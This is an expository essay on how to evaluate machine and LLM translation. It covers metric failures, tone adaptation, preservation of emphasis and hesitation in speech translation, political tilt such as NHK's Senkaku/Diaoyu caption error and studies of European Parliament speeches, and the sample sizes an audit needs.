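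In one Malayalam message, a speaker at the back gate of a station tells a friend, "Don't come here; stay where you are." Qwen3-32B translated this as "Come here; you stand there." COMET scored the translation 0.78 because most of the words were right, but the human rater gave it 1. In a Punjabi message, the speaker warned someone not to take advice from Surinder, who was a complete fool. In the translation, somebody had made a fool of himself by not listening to Surinder. COMET scored it 0.76, and the rater again gave it 1.

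Across all 416 translations, however, COMET had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings. This does not necessarily contradict Haznitrama and Oh, because the figure pools the output of four models of very different quality, and pooling also made metrics look better in their study. COMET also had reference translations to compare with, unlike CometKiwi. Singh and colleagues do not report correlations within each model, which would be the fairer comparison. With only one rater per language, they also cannot tell whether a language's low ratings come from a strict rater or from bad translations.

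### Whose sense of tone should count?

Some adaptation is necessary to convey what the speaker meant. In another *VakyArth* item, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, a conventional way of inviting them to stay and eat. A literal English translation sounds like advice on hygiene. "Won't you stay and eat?" changes nearly every word but keeps the kindness of the invitation. Choosing *Sie* for a polite landlord is a similar adaptation.

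The case is different when the interpreter changes the speaker's attitude. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five workplace emails by American employees into Japanese. One prompt only asked for a translation, another said that the recipient was Japanese, and a third explained Japanese business norms. Fifty native speakers rated the tone of the translations and how likely they would be to comply with the request. Cultural guidance improved the fit with Japanese norms, but translations from the more refined prompts also dropped assertive phrases and added apologies that were not in the English.

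An employee asking for a deadline extension may welcome an extra apology, but it could badly hurt one who is disputing blame for a missed deadline, because it looks like an admission to the manager. The Japanese raters could not detect that problem by judging whether the email was suitably polite.

Politer translations do not always score higher on Haznitrama and Oh's checklists. A Korean translation of a superior's sarcastic Bengali remark to a subordinate lost marks for being too polite, a penalty that helps preserve a speaker's intended harshness. But an Indonesian translation of another Bengali line met only 9 of 23 criteria, partly because it kept a blunt refusal instead of attributing it to circumstances. The checklist was right if the refusal sounds ordinary in Bengali but rude in Indonesian, and wrong if the speaker meant to be blunt. Only someone who knows how the line sounds to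 Bengali speakers can decide.

Under Hale's standard for court interpreters, which is useful here, listeners should get the same impression as listeners to the original. An interpreter may change the wording as much as necessary to keep an insult insulting or an invitation warm, but may not make a firm speaker sound milder because the audience prefers that. If a speaker asks to sound milder, an adaptedness score would measure whether the interpreter complied.

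Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, come close to measuring this. They used native speakers' ratings to train separate programs to score politeness, intimacy and formality in each language, and compared each source's score with its translation's. The best system, Google Translate, had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the translations' scores kept the same order and relative spacing as the sources' scores. Translations from English also clustered around neutral politeness more than texts by native speakers did. The systems date from before mid-2025, and the native texts were not versions of the same messages, so this is only modest evidence about current models. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) provides similar evidence, since people who edited the machine translations generally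 restored emotional words.

A correlation would miss a consistent shift in tone. If every translation scored 0.2 higher for politeness than its source, the correlation would still be 1, although every speaker would sound more polite than they were. The average signed difference would show the shift, provided that 0.6 on the Japanese scale means the same as 0.6 on the English one. Bilingual raters could check that by reading pairs of Japanese and English messages with equal scores and saying whether one sounds more polite.

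## Emphasis and hesitation in translated speech

Prosody (the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech) can change what a sentence implies, but a checklist for a written message cannot cover it. *EmphAssess* (de Seyssel, D'Avirro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "I never said he stole my bag," which implies different things depending on which word is stressed.

| Stressed word | What a listener is likely to infer |
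|---|---|
| I | Somebody else said it |
| he | Somebody else stole it |
| stole | He got it some other way, perhaps by borrowing it |
| bag | He stole something else |

The transcript is the same in all four cases. A machine interpreter that works through text translates from this transcript, which doesn't record the stress, and its synthetic voice stresses whatever it normally would. If the speaker stressed "he" and the Spanish voice stresses the word for "bag", a denial that he was the thief becomes a hint that he stole something else.

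Stress can also change which translation is correct. In "These are German teachers", an example from *Speech is More Than Words* (2024), stress on "German" calls for *Deutschlehrer* (people who teach German), and stress on "teachers" calls for *deutsche Lehrer* (teachers from Germany). The paper tested systems on pairs of recordings with the same words but different prosody. Systems that translated directly from the audio did better than those that transcribed it first, but even the direct systems often encoded the prosody internally without changing the translation.

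Languages also differ in how they mark emphasis. English speakers mostly use their voices. Spanish speakers usually leave out "he" because the verb makes it clear, so including *él* can add emphasis. Mandarin speakers can put the word *shì* before the part they want to emphasise, and Japanese speakers can choose a different particle. A test that only checks for stressed words will miss some of these.

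### Scoring emphasis word by word

EmphAssess, which researchers at Meta built, was an early attempt to score emphasis automatically in any translation, without a fixed reference. It works in five steps:

1. The test set contains 299 English sentences with the emphasis in various places, which makes 913 versions. Four synthetic voices read each one, and the emphasised words are known in advance.
2. The system under test translates the recording. A speech recogniser writes down the result and notes when each word starts and ends.
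3. An alignment program matches the English words with the translated ones, to find where the emphasis belongs.
4. A classifier labels every 20-millisecond slice of the translated speech as emphasised or not. A word counts as emphasised if more than half of its slices do.
5. The program compares the words that should have emphasis with the words that have it.

Precision is the share of emphasised words in the rendition that should be emphasised. Recall is the share of words that should be emphasised that are. F1 combines the two:

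F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system translates ten sentences that each have one emphasised word. It stresses the right word in six sentences, the wrong word in two, and no word in two. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/10, or 0.6, and F1 is about 0.67. A misplaced stress lowers both precision and recall, while a missing stress lowers only recall. The heavier penalty for misplaced stress seems right, because it suggests something the speaker didn't mean, while a missing stress leaves the speaker's implication open.

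Meta's translation model SeamlessM4T scored 14 per cent for conveying emphasis from English to Spanish. De Seyssel and colleagues treat zero as the chance level, because a system that ignores emphasis should not produce any. But a voice that stressed one word at random in each seven-word sentence would also score about 14 per cent, so the result is hardly evidence that the model conveyed any emphasis.

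The highest score a system could realistically reach was also low. When human translators marked the emphasis in Spanish and a synthetic voice read their versions, the score was only 58 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for the English recordings scored against themselves. De Seyssel and colleagues suggest several reasons: the Spanish voices stressed words weakly, the Spanish classifier was less accurate, and Spanish may express some emphasis through wording. A Spanish score of 50 per cent would therefore be close to the realistic maximum.

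The classifier may also detect emphasis that people miss. On the English test recordings, it had an F1 of 93 per cent. Human annotators who heard a sample of the recordings without any context marked only half of the emphasised words, although 86 per cent of the words they marked were correct. A system could therefore get credit for emphasis that its audience would not notice. On recordings of real people, some of them whispering or laughing, the classifier's F1 fell to 78 per cent.

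### Putting the stress into the text

A pipeline can preserve emphasis by marking it in the text. The system in *STRESSTRANSFER* (Chen, Song and Nakamura, 2025) translates English speech into Chinese text with asterisks around the words to stress, and a speech synthesiser then reads the marked text aloud. For its training data, several language models translated English sentences with known stress, and another model picked the best translation of each.

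EmphST-Bench has 218 short English recordings with Chinese translations whose emphasis people have checked. An LLM judge found the emphasis correct in 68.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's written translations and 47.4 per cent of GPT-4o's. A pipeline with a separate stress detector reached 72.9 per cent. StressTransfer did better than both commercial models, but its lead almost disappeared once the text was turned into speech. Human raters accepted the emphasis in 46 per cent of its spoken translations, compared with 45 per cent for Gemini with a synthetic voice, 41.3 per cent for GPT-4o's audio version and 11 per cent for one of Meta's Seamless models. Different judges scored the two stages, but Gemini's fall from 68 to 45 per cent suggests that the voice often failed to produce the stress indicated in the text.

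Training on emphasis data reduced translation quality very little. On a standard English-to-Chinese test, adding the data lowered BLEU from 47.4 to 46.9 and COMET from 0.836 to 0.835.

The LLM judge's F1 of 0.93 against a panel of seven people is weak evidence of its accuracy. The other published figures imply that about 88 per cent of the panel's labels were positive, so a judge that labelled every item positive would have scored 0.94.

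Members of the same group then worked on the synthetic voice in *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They recorded two Mandarin speakers reading sentences with stress on marked syllables, and used the recordings to improve the voice and train a new stress detector. Mandarin needed its own detector because it uses pitch to tell words apart, which makes stress harder to recognise. A detector with the EmphAssess design found 18 per cent of the stressed characters, while the new one found 89 per cent, though only in recordings of the two speakers it had learned from.

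The table compares the judgements of six bilingual listeners with the automatic score, which is the share of stressed English words whose Chinese counterpart is also stressed.

| System | Automatic score | Success according to listeners |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 60.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.7% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 25.2% | 25% |
| StressTransfer with standard voice | 24.6% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with standard voice | 15.7% | 17% |

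Since the new voice and the detector were trained on the same recordings, the detector might have scored that voice too highly. But the new voice had an even larger lead in the listeners' judgements, so this bias can't explain most of it. The automatic score is less convincing for single sentences. It matched the listeners' judgements on 79 per cent of 100 outputs, but they rejected roughly 70 per cent, so rejecting every output would have matched about 70 per cent of the time. The score also measures only recall, so a voice that stressed every syllable could get full marks.

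StressTransfer and Gemini both scored much lower here than in the 2025 test, although the sentences came from the same collection. The voice, the raters and the sample were different, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

Tests of later speech models cover expression in general more than stress. Song and Nakamura (2026), in *PACT*, recorded bilingual people re-enacting lines from their own spontaneous conversations in the other language. The re-enactments show how the same person would express the same intent in Spanish and in English, which makes them a better standard than the sound of the source. Translating from Spanish into English, GPT-Audio-1.5 scored 40 out of 100 for similarity to the re-enactments, Qwen3.5-LiveTranslate scored 68, and Meta's SeamlessExpressive, a 2023 model, scored 72. Song and Nakamura's own system scored 79, but it uses the same kind of acoustic features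 as the measure, and the test had only 30 pairs of recordings.

A system can translate speech accurately without preserving the speaker's expression. *STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems between Chinese and English. The pipelines translated most accurately but scored about 1.7 out of 5 for preserving emotion. The best system scored 3.82 for emotion, and none scored above 2.31 for laughter, sighs and similar sounds.

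### Emphasis without a matching word

The landlord who stressed "you" wanted Ms Novak to bring the keys herself. A good German version might be *Sie müssen die Schlüssel bis Freitag persönlich zurückgeben*, which would tell her this by stressing *persönlich* ("in person"). EmphAssess would match "you" with *Sie* and record a miss because *Sie* is unstressed, then record a false alarm for *persönlich*. This sentence would score zero, while a literal version with a stressed *Sie* would get full marks.

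De Seyssel and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only sentences whose emphasised word consistently matched a word in German, French, Spanish and Chinese. This makes the scores more reliable, but the test leaves out many of the sentences in which a translator would have to express the emphasis differently.

Even in professional dubbing, speakers copy little of the original prosody word by word. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (Xie, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026) matched the words in about 49,000 pairs of television lines and compared the pitch of each matched part. Between English and German, Spanish or French, the average correlation was 0.23 to 0.25, where 1 would mean that pitch was higher and lower in all the same places. For loudness, it was about 0.18. A follow-up, *Lexical Tone and Word Order Matter in Translation* (Xie, Ulgen and colleagues, 2026), found pitch correlations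 with English of only 0.08 for Japanese, 0.11 for Vietnamese, 0.12 for Korean, 0.13 for Mandarin and 0.15 for Thai.

Tone is only part of the reason. Removing the estimated effect of word tones raised the figures for Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai by less than 0.03, and Korean has no such tones. Word order seems to matter too. When the researchers paired the matched parts of Japanese and English lines by spoken order instead of by meaning, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.14. The two versions may share an overall melody even if corresponding words don't sound alike.

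These figures make pitch correlation a poor target for machine interpreters, because a machine that copied the English melody exactly would sound unlike a human performance. They don't show how much emphasis the dubbing actors kept, since nobody asked listeners and actors also have to fit the lip movements on screen. Word alignment also limits the comparison, because the program could match 67 per cent of the English words with French ones but only 42 per cent with Japanese and 39 per cent with Korean. Even on a German–English benchmark, about 18 per cent of its matches were wrong.

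General quality metrics don't reliably detect whether a translation reflects how the speaker said something. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on two translations of a recording, only one of which suited the speaker's delivery. No metric reliably scored the suitable one higher, even among those that could process the audio. Some models' internal data contained the speaker's intonation, but the models didn't use it in scoring, probably because their training included few examples in which it mattered.

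An audience test would avoid the alignment problem. After hearing the Spanish version of the sentence about the bag, listeners could say whether the speaker thinks somebody else stole it. The translation would pass if they answered correctly, whether they relied on the voice or the wording.

### What happens to "um"

Unlike stress, hesitation is easy to write down, but translation systems often remove it. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*, Züfle, Teleki and colleagues (2026) had people translate 80 passages from recorded American telephone calls into eight languages, keeping disfluencies such as filled pauses ("um"), phrases like "you know", and false starts that the speaker then corrects. They compared these translations with the written output of translation systems.

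Human annotators marked 3,154 errors in the output of four systems. The largest category was omitted disfluencies, with 1,098 errors. In another 446 cases, a system added a disfluency or used the wrong type. The disfluency errors therefore mostly made hesitant speakers seem more fluent than they were.

The annotators scored each translation separately for style (how well it kept the disfluencies) and meaning. The published averages for each system come from an LLM judge, not from these annotators. Canary, which translates directly from audio, averaged between 75 and 80 out of 100 for meaning, depending on the language, but only 37 to 43 for style. Tower, a language model that worked from a human transcript that included every "uh", averaged 71 to 78 for style in every language except Arabic. These scores suggest that translation through text can keep hesitations if the transcript includes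 them.

The human ratings also show how well automatic metrics agree with human judgments of each quality. The table gives the average rank correlation between metric scores and human ratings across different translations of the same passage.

| Metric | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with a reference | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| chrF | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| CometKiwi | 0.27 | 0.33 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.27 means that the metric and the annotator rank two translations in the same order about 63 per cent of the time, and 0.40 means about 70 per cent. chrF did relatively well on style because it compared the output with a reference that contained the hesitations. CometKiwi was trained mainly on fluent translations, so it is unlikely to penalise a system for removing hesitations.

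Züfle and colleagues also added different types of disfluency to clean transcripts and measured how translation quality changed. False starts lowered the score by three to four points, while "um" and "you know" made no measurable difference. The score came from CometKiwi, the metric that tracked style least well, so although the result is reasonable evidence that false starts confuse translation systems, it doesn't show that losing an "um" is harmless.

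### Should a translation keep the hesitation?

To find out what hesitation conveys, Züfle and colleagues asked 18 people to name the speaker's emotions in the original English. Some heard the recording, some read a full transcript and some read a cleaned transcript, with the disfluencies removed. In one passage, a speaker hesitantly recalled attending seminars. When people heard the recording or read the full transcript, 7 per cent of the emotions they named were negative, compared with 75 per cent when they read the cleaned transcript.

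That was one of the most extreme cases, and the overall pattern is less clear. Readers of the cleaned transcripts rated sadness and fear as slightly more intense. But by one way of classifying the answers, 34 per cent of the emotions they named were negative, compared with 39 per cent among readers of the full transcripts. The experiment shows that removing hesitation can change an impression, but not that it reliably makes speakers seem more negative. It also didn't test translations, so it can't show whether a Spanish "eh" affects listeners the way an English "uh" does.

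Whether tidying a speaker's words is appropriate depends on the occasion, as with human interpreters' edits. Tidier text helps people reading live captions, who have little time, but it can misrepresent a witness in court.

Removing an "um" rarely does harm, but removing a false start can hide a speaker's doubt. Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I took two, no, I think three tablets." "I took three tablets" is easier to read, but the doctor no longer knows that the patient is unsure of the dose. An intermediary that removes false starts therefore needs to keep the doubt they reveal, if necessary by saying "probably three".

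Speakers could in principle choose whether a translation keeps their disfluencies, but some systems follow that request better than others. When Züfle and colleagues added an instruction to keep disfluencies, Gemini's output moved closer to the human translations in all eight languages, but Llama's moved further away in several, by as much as 17 points on chrF's 100-point scale.

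## Political speech and the search for systematic tilt

A translated name can put a speaker on the wrong side of a political dispute. On 10 February 2025 NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported in English on China's reaction to a US-Japan summit. The live stream had automatic captions in nine languages. According to The Japan News' *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), an employee noticed that some Chinese captions read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". Diaoyu is the name used by China, which claims the islands, but Japan controls them and calls them the Senkaku Islands. NHK ended the captions in every language that day. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the translations had proved unstable and that NHK urgently needed its own AI system.

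The name probably changed during translation. Jiji Press' *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) explains that NHK turned the English audio into English subtitles, which Google's AI then translated. NHK's English followed Japanese usage, as when NHK World Radio Japan's *English News at 14:00 (JST), February 12* (2025) referred to "Okinawa Prefecture's Senkaku Islands" two days later.

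### Why natural Chinese was not enough

A checker who asked only whether the captions were natural Chinese could easily have approved them. Diaoyu is the usual name in mainland China, and a reader there might have found the Japanese name odd. A fact check could also miss the problem, because both names refer to the same islands. Back-translation might not reveal it either, since a program that turns "Senkaku" into the Chinese name may well turn the Chinese name back into "Senkaku". Spanish captions could embarrass a British minister in the same way, because Spanish speakers usually call the Falkland Islands the Malvinas.

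To catch the error, a checker needs a list of the names NHK uses and the identity of the speaker. If the programme had quoted a Chinese official, "Diaoyu" would have been correct in the quotation but still wrong in the newsreader's own words. The caption that put the Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture combined China's name with Japan's claim, which neither government would do.

A general instruction to be faithful might not have helped. *ETHICA-MT* (2026), a benchmark of ethical conflicts in translation, found that current language models mostly prioritise faithfulness to the source over other aims. That is the right priority for a broadcaster's captions, but a model could still treat "Diaoyu" as the faithful Chinese word for "Senkaku".

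The captions carried a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete, but it did not identify which words might be wrong. Yahoo News Japan's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025) reports that NHK had already found similar mistakes from the preceding four days. If those mistakes involved the same substitution, they were drift rather than an isolated error, because each would have moved NHK's wording towards China's.

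NHK had reason to be sensitive about the islands. In August 2024, an announcer reading its Chinese radio news departed from the script for about 20 seconds to say that the islands belonged to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Senkaku is Chinese territory*. Japan's communications ministry announced in *NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (2024) that it had issued NHK a warning over the broadcast. A human intermediary can slant a message too, but any Chinese speaker with the script could spot the sentences this announcer added, whereas the captions changed only one name.

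### Eight political groups in 420 language pairs

Checking how a system handles a disputed name is easy once someone thinks to do it. Testing whether the system conveys some politicians' messages less faithfully than others' is harder, because it requires many speeches by people whose politics the researchers know.

*Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) uses speeches from the European Parliament, which published official translations in many languages. The researchers matched 21 language versions sentence by sentence and recorded each speaker's political group. Their test set contains 23,386 sentences from 2011. Five language models translated every sentence from each language into the other 20, for a total of 420 language pairs and about 9.8 million translations per model. The researchers compared these with the official translations using BLEU,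 which counts shared words, and COMET, which predicts human ratings.

They could not simply average the scores, because scores in different languages are not comparable. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the five models, had a BLEU score of 50.1 from English into Spanish and 19.0 from English into Estonian, but this does not mean that its Spanish was two and a half times as good. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the political groups within each language pair and combined the rankings with a Borda count, a method that comes from voting:

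1. For one model and one language pair, the researchers rank the eight groups by their average translation score.
2. The group with the lowest score gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on up to 7 for the group with the highest.
3. They repeat this for all 420 pairs and average each group's points.

A group that came first in one pair and fourth in another would average (7 + 4) / 2, or 5.5. If a model treated all groups equally, their order would vary at random from pair to pair, and each would average (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) / 8, or 3.5.

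The table gives the lowest and highest Borda count for each group across the five models.

| Political group | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left (NGL) | 0.34–0.94 | 1.06–1.41 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 5.22–5.82 | 4.77–5.22 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 1.06–1.63 | 3.44–3.81 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 4.51–5.26 | 4.73–5.13 |
| European People's Party (EPP, centre-right) | 5.81–6.72 | 4.41–5.17 |
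| European Conservatives and Reformists | 3.20–4.32 | 3.02–4.16 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 3.44–4.49 | 2.84–3.33 |
| Members outside any group | 0.79–2.40 | 1.45–2.20 |

By COMET, the EPP came close to ranking first in every language pair, and the NGL came close to ranking last. The three large groups near the centre did best, while the NGL and the members outside any group, many of them from the far right, did worst, so the scores do not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The result for the Greens depends on the metric. By BLEU, they were almost exactly where equal treatment would put them, but by COMET they were near the bottom.

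### Worse is not the same as slanted

These scores measure quality but, like an MQM total, do not show the direction of a change. If a member says that the Commission has "betrayed" fishermen, a translation that uses "disappointed" gets the same BLEU score as one that uses "robbed".

The NGL's low ranking could therefore mean that the models softened its speeches, made them sound more extreme, or made more mistakes of no political significance. A group could also rank first even though the system softened its speeches, if the translations were fluent and otherwise accurate. Unequal quality is a problem in itself, since a politician whose speeches are translated clumsily will persuade fewer people. It is a different problem from systematic tilt, and improving translation quality in general is more likely to fix it.

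### How large is the gap, and is it political?

A Borda count hides the size of the differences. A group that trailed by a hundredth of a point in every language pair would get zero, the same as a group whose translated speeches were unintelligible. Lerner and Yvon acknowledge this and also report Llama-3.1-70B's BLEU scores for each group and target language. The EPP scored higher than the NGL in all 21 languages, but the average gap was only 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. The gap ranged from 0.6 in Bulgarian to 3.1 in Portuguese.

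On these figures, the speaker's language affected the score far more than membership in the NGL did. When the same model translated the same sentences into English, it scored 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

Using 3.5 as the fair value also assumes that all groups' speeches are equally hard to translate. A group that used longer sentences or rarer words would rank low even if the model had no political preference. Testing 420 language pairs does not remove this problem, because the same sentences appear in every pair. A few NGL members with an unusual style could lower the group's rank in all 420.

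Lerner and Yvon checked whether differences in topic explained the result, using the parliamentary committee recorded with each sentence as a stand-in for its topic. The political group still had a significant effect in at least 405 of the 420 pairs by COMET, and in 255 to 331 by BLEU. But the committee is a poor guide to what a sentence is about. In their example, "In Europe, we have freedom of the press" is labelled with the transport committee, apparently because its speaker sat on it. Topic could therefore explain more of the gap than this check suggests.

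A member gives a speech in one language, so only 20 of the 420 pairs start from the speaker's own words. The other 400 start from an official translation, which may already have changed the tone. Lerner and Yvon found that the original language had its own effect but did not explain the effect of the political group.

The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are modest by current standards, with between four and 70 billion parameters. Greater size did not help within the Llama family, where the smaller and larger models' rankings had a correlation of 0.98, but that is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The speeches are old enough to have been in the models' training data. Only 0.2 per cent of Qwen3-8B's translations matched the official version exactly, so it had probably not memorised many. Lerner and Yvon say people should confirm the findings on a smaller sample before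 anyone acts on them.

Lerner and Yvon looked for the cause in a mid-2026 follow-up, *Sur l'équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues*. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to a text. The models tended to translate a group's speeches worse when the official translations had higher perplexity. This was already true of versions that had only learned to predict text and had not yet been trained as assistants. For those versions, the correlations between perplexity and the Borda counts ranged from −0.57 to −0.95. They conclude that the inequality comes from this early training and that later training hardly changes it.

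The correlation fits that explanation, but it also fits a less political one, because text that is hard to translate also tends to be improbable. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the NGL did so badly. When Lerner and Yvon measured perplexity without showing the models the source, all five assigned higher probability to the NGL's sentences than to those of the Greens, the Conservatives and Reformists, and the members outside any group.

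Perplexity needs no reference translation, which allowed the study to extend to party manifestos and national parliamentary debates in 36 languages. Social democrats did slightly better than far-right and nationalist parties, but the radical left and the centre also did badly. This again suggests that a simple preference for left or right does not explain the differences.

### Looking for slant directly

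Two experiments from 2026 resemble tests of slanted translation but measure something else. In *We're Cooked!* (September 2026), Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov asked eight models to translate English recipes into the language of the user's "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. They wrote the requests in 17 languages and collected 15,680 responses. The models often guessed which language was meant. Every model sometimes answered requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani with a Russian translation, and requests in Hebrew with an Arabic one.

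Such guesses can be political, but they concern which language the user wants. When a model translated a recipe, the researchers recorded the language it chose but did not assess whether the translation changed the recipe's content or tone. They warn against reading a language choice as an endorsement, since it may only reflect what was common in the training data. A speaker should want an intermediary to ask when instructions are unclear, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the user to name the language more often than the other models did.

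In *The Language You Ask In*, Smirnov (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 an English version of a 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civil society groups set out "red lines" for the new president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Smirnov asked the model to translate the statement and then analyse it, in one conversation in Russian and another in Ukrainian. The two analyses gave largely the same facts, but the Russian one called the signatories a "quasi-elite" engaged in "ideological supervision", while the Ukrainian one called them a "professionalized, pro-Western civic elite" that restrained the government from below.

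Gorovaia and colleagues cite this as evidence that translation is not politically neutral, but Smirnov reports differences in the analyses, not the translations. The experiment does suggest that when people ask an AI system what a foreign politician meant, the answer may depend on the language of the question. Even that conclusion is tentative, because a model's answers vary from one conversation to the next. Smirnov would need to repeat each conversation many times to show that conversations in the two languages differ more than two conversations in Russian do.

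Levit and colleagues (2025) studied translations of politically controversial texts between Hebrew and English. According to Smirnov's summary, ChatGPT-4 shifted texts to the left when translating into English and to the right when translating into Hebrew. Gorovaia and colleagues add that the effect was inconsistent across models.

If the result for ChatGPT-4 holds, an auditor who pooled the two translation directions might find an average shift near zero even though speakers of both languages were being misrepresented. A round-trip translation could also hide the problem, because a text that moved left on the way into English might move right again on the way back. The pattern may arise because the model drifts towards wording common in the target language, as Google's system did with the islands. An auditor who tested only one direction could mistake this for a fixed political bias.

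Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, offer a more general method. They compare a text's stance, meaning the opinion it expresses, before and after translation, and use two standard statistical tests to look for a systematic shift. McNemar's test counts only the texts whose stance changes. If b texts change from critical to supportive and c change from supportive to critical, the usual statistic is:

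(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a system translates 1,000 opinions about a new law. Forty change from critical to supportive and 20 change the other way. The test statistic is the squared difference between these two counts divided by their sum, which is 20² / 60, or about 6.7. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5 per cent of the time, so 6.7 would be good evidence of tilt. With 30 changes each way, the statistic is zero, although the system has reversed 60 opinions. An auditor therefore also needs to report the total number of changes.

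Shafiabadi and Yvon first tried the tests on translations they had deliberately distorted, and the tests responded to different degrees of distortion. They then applied the tests to twelve multilingual models, none of which reliably preserved stance in every language direction tested. This standard is demanding, since a model can fail it by shifting opinions in just one language direction, but the result is the clearest evidence so far that machine translation can change the opinion a text expresses.

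Any such test depends on labelling stance equally well in both languages. If a program tends to label German text as more critical than equivalent English text, even perfect translations into German will appear slanted. Running trusted human translations through the same test would show how much of a shift comes from the labelling.

An earlier study, *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023), used sentiment classifiers to compare originals with translations by three open models in five languages. The proportions of the sentiment labels shifted, but not consistently enough for the researchers to call it a bias. Sentiment also differs from stance. "I am delighted that this terrible law has failed" sounds cheerful but expresses opposition to the law.

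A cleaner design would use pairs of messages that differ only in their target, such as "The Socialists lied to voters about the budget" and "The Conservatives lied to voters about the budget". The two messages share a topic and style and are about equally hard to translate, so none of these could explain a difference between the translations. If the system changed "lied" to "were mistaken" more often for one party than for the other across many such pairs, it would be protecting that party from criticism.

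### How many messages an audit needs

A broadcaster or parliament checking its own system has to decide how many translations bilingual readers should examine. The number depends on whether it wants to find any distortion at all or compare two groups of speakers.

Suppose a distortion occurs in a share p of messages. The chance that a random sample of n messages contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this chance to reach 95 per cent, n must be at least:

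n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1 per cent of messages are distorted, the auditor needs 299 messages for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one distortion, assuming the checker notices every one. A checker who catches 60 per cent of distortions will notice one in only 0.6 per cent of messages, which raises the number needed to 498. Checkers can miss far more than that. Raters at the Conference on Machine Translation marked only 21 per cent of the errors that highly skilled translators found, and at that rate the auditor would need 1,426 messages.

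A sample of this kind can reveal that a problem exists, but one softened sentence is no evidence that the system softens some people's speech more than others'. To compare two groups, the auditor can count softened messages in each and use the two-proportion Z-test, which Shafiabadi and Yvon also adapted. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of messages needed from each group is approximately:

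n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. For softening rates of 5 and 3 per cent, the sample needed is about 1,500 messages from each group. At a minute per message, checking all 3,000 would take 50 hours.

| True softening rates | Share of softenings the checker catches | Messages needed from each group |
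|---|---|---|
| 5% and 3% | All | About 1,500 |
| 5% and 3% | 60% | About 2,550 |
| 5% and 4% | All | About 6,700 |

Checkers can also report a difference that does not exist. If a system softens 5 per cent of each group's messages, but a checker notices every case in one group and only 60 per cent in the other, the measured rates will be 5 and 3 per cent. A checker who sympathises with one party might well read its speeches more attentively. Removing speakers' names and parties helps, but the content of a speech often reveals them, so it also helps to have people with different politics check the same messages.

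The formulas treat messages as independent, but 1,500 sentences from one speech are weak evidence about a party. Suppose the auditor takes 30 messages from each of 50 politicians, and results for the same politician have a correlation of 0.05. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, to nearly 3,700 messages per group. Taking fewer messages from each of more politicians makes this increase smaller.

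Comparing many groups can also produce false alarms. An auditor who compared each of eight political groups with the overall average in 20 languages would run 160 tests. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each, about eight would look significant even if the system treated everyone alike. The auditor can address this by retesting any significant result on new messages.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find errors that affect only certain subjects. If one caption in 1,000 mentioned the Senkaku Islands and the system got the name wrong every time, NHK would have needed a random sample of about 3,000 captions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error. Even if the system chose the wrong name only half the time, five separate test sentences about the islands would have had a 97 per cent chance of exposing it. Testing a list of sensitive names every day costs almost nothing,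 and it would also catch a fault that appears when the supplier updates its model.
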